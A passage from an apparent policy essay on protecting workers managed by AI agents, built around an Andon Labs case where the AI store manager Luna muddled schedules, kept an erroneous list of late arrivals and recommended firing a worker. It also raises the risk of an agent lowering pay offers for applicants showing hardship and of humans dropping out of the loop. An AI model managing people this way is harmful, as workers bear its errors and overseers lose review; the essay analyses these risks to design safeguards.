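**Guaranteed pay** makes the owner bear the cost when the AI manages badly. Luna once muddled the schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. If Johnson lost three eight-hour shifts, a guarantee covering scheduled hours would pay him $576. An owner who has to pay for such mistakes may hire fewer people, but also has a reason to fix the scheduling. For single tasks, a marketplace could hold the client's money before work starts, though this ties up cash and leads to arguments about whether the job was done properly.

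**Notice of changes** makes a business slower to adapt, which is partly its purpose. An agent can rewrite a handbook in seconds, but a worker may need weeks to rearrange childcare or find another job. It is unclear whether the staff had any warning before Luna changed the handbook over phone use. An AI manager that has forgotten a rule for months should also give notice before it enforces the rule again. The employee who was late had less reason to complain about notice, having already received a written warning.

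**Refusal without penalty** means that a worker can turn down extra shifts or unsafe tasks without losing hours, pay or standing. It does not cover turning up an hour late for a shift she accepted. Some shifts will go unfilled as a result. The agents Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received, so their staff seem to have been quite free to refuse work. But that freedom depended on the agents' readiness to approve requests, and a software update could suddenly end it.

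**Reasons and human review** take up managers' time. Stan (2026) confirms in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that people reviewed Luna's recommendation to fire the worker before acting on it, as California's SB 947 will require in many such cases. But Andon Labs was reviewing a recommendation it had prompted, so the review was hardly independent. Someone else, with the power to reject the recommendation, should have heard from the employee and then checked it.

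Andon Labs warns that, as AI-run businesses develop, humans "will not be able to stay in the loop" and its guarantees to workers will become "intractable". This is plausible for the thousands of small decisions an agent makes about stock and shifts, but much less convincing for dismissals. Suppose a company with 1,000 workers dismisses 50 a year, and a person spends three hours reviewing each dismissal. The reviews would take 150 hours a year, which is less than four weeks of one person's time. Guaranteed pay needs even less human attention, because payroll software can provide it.

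**Portable records** might have helped the applicant Luna chose as a replacement. Luna could not reach any of the applicant's referees, but gave the applicant a paid trial shift and recommended hiring anyway. Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference, and the applicant did not get the job. A verified record from an earlier employer might have met that requirement. Such records cost money to keep and can be wrong, as Luna's list of six late arrivals was. A bad record that follows workers everywhere makes it harder for them to leave a job, so they should be able to correct their records and choose whether to share them. Even then, a new employer may assume that an applicant who shares nothing has a bad record.

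**A ban on using inferred need to set pay** would cost employers the extra profit they could make from people with few options. Some employers could also argue, as with individualised pay on delivery apps, that they would create fewer jobs if they had to pay everyone the same. The ban would still let employers pay more for experience or night shifts.

This rule would be hard to enforce by reading the agent's instructions, because a model may respond to signs of hardship without being asked to. A better method is to run the same interview many times, changing only whether the applicant mentions overdue rent, and compare the pay the agent offers. Andon Labs already replays its agents' decisions this way, so the test should not be expensive. The company would have to repeat it whenever it changed the model, and keep a record of which model made each offer. Even for the dismissal, press accounts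 disagree about which model Luna was running on. The Star says it was Claude Opus 4.8, and Stan says it was Sonnet 4.6.
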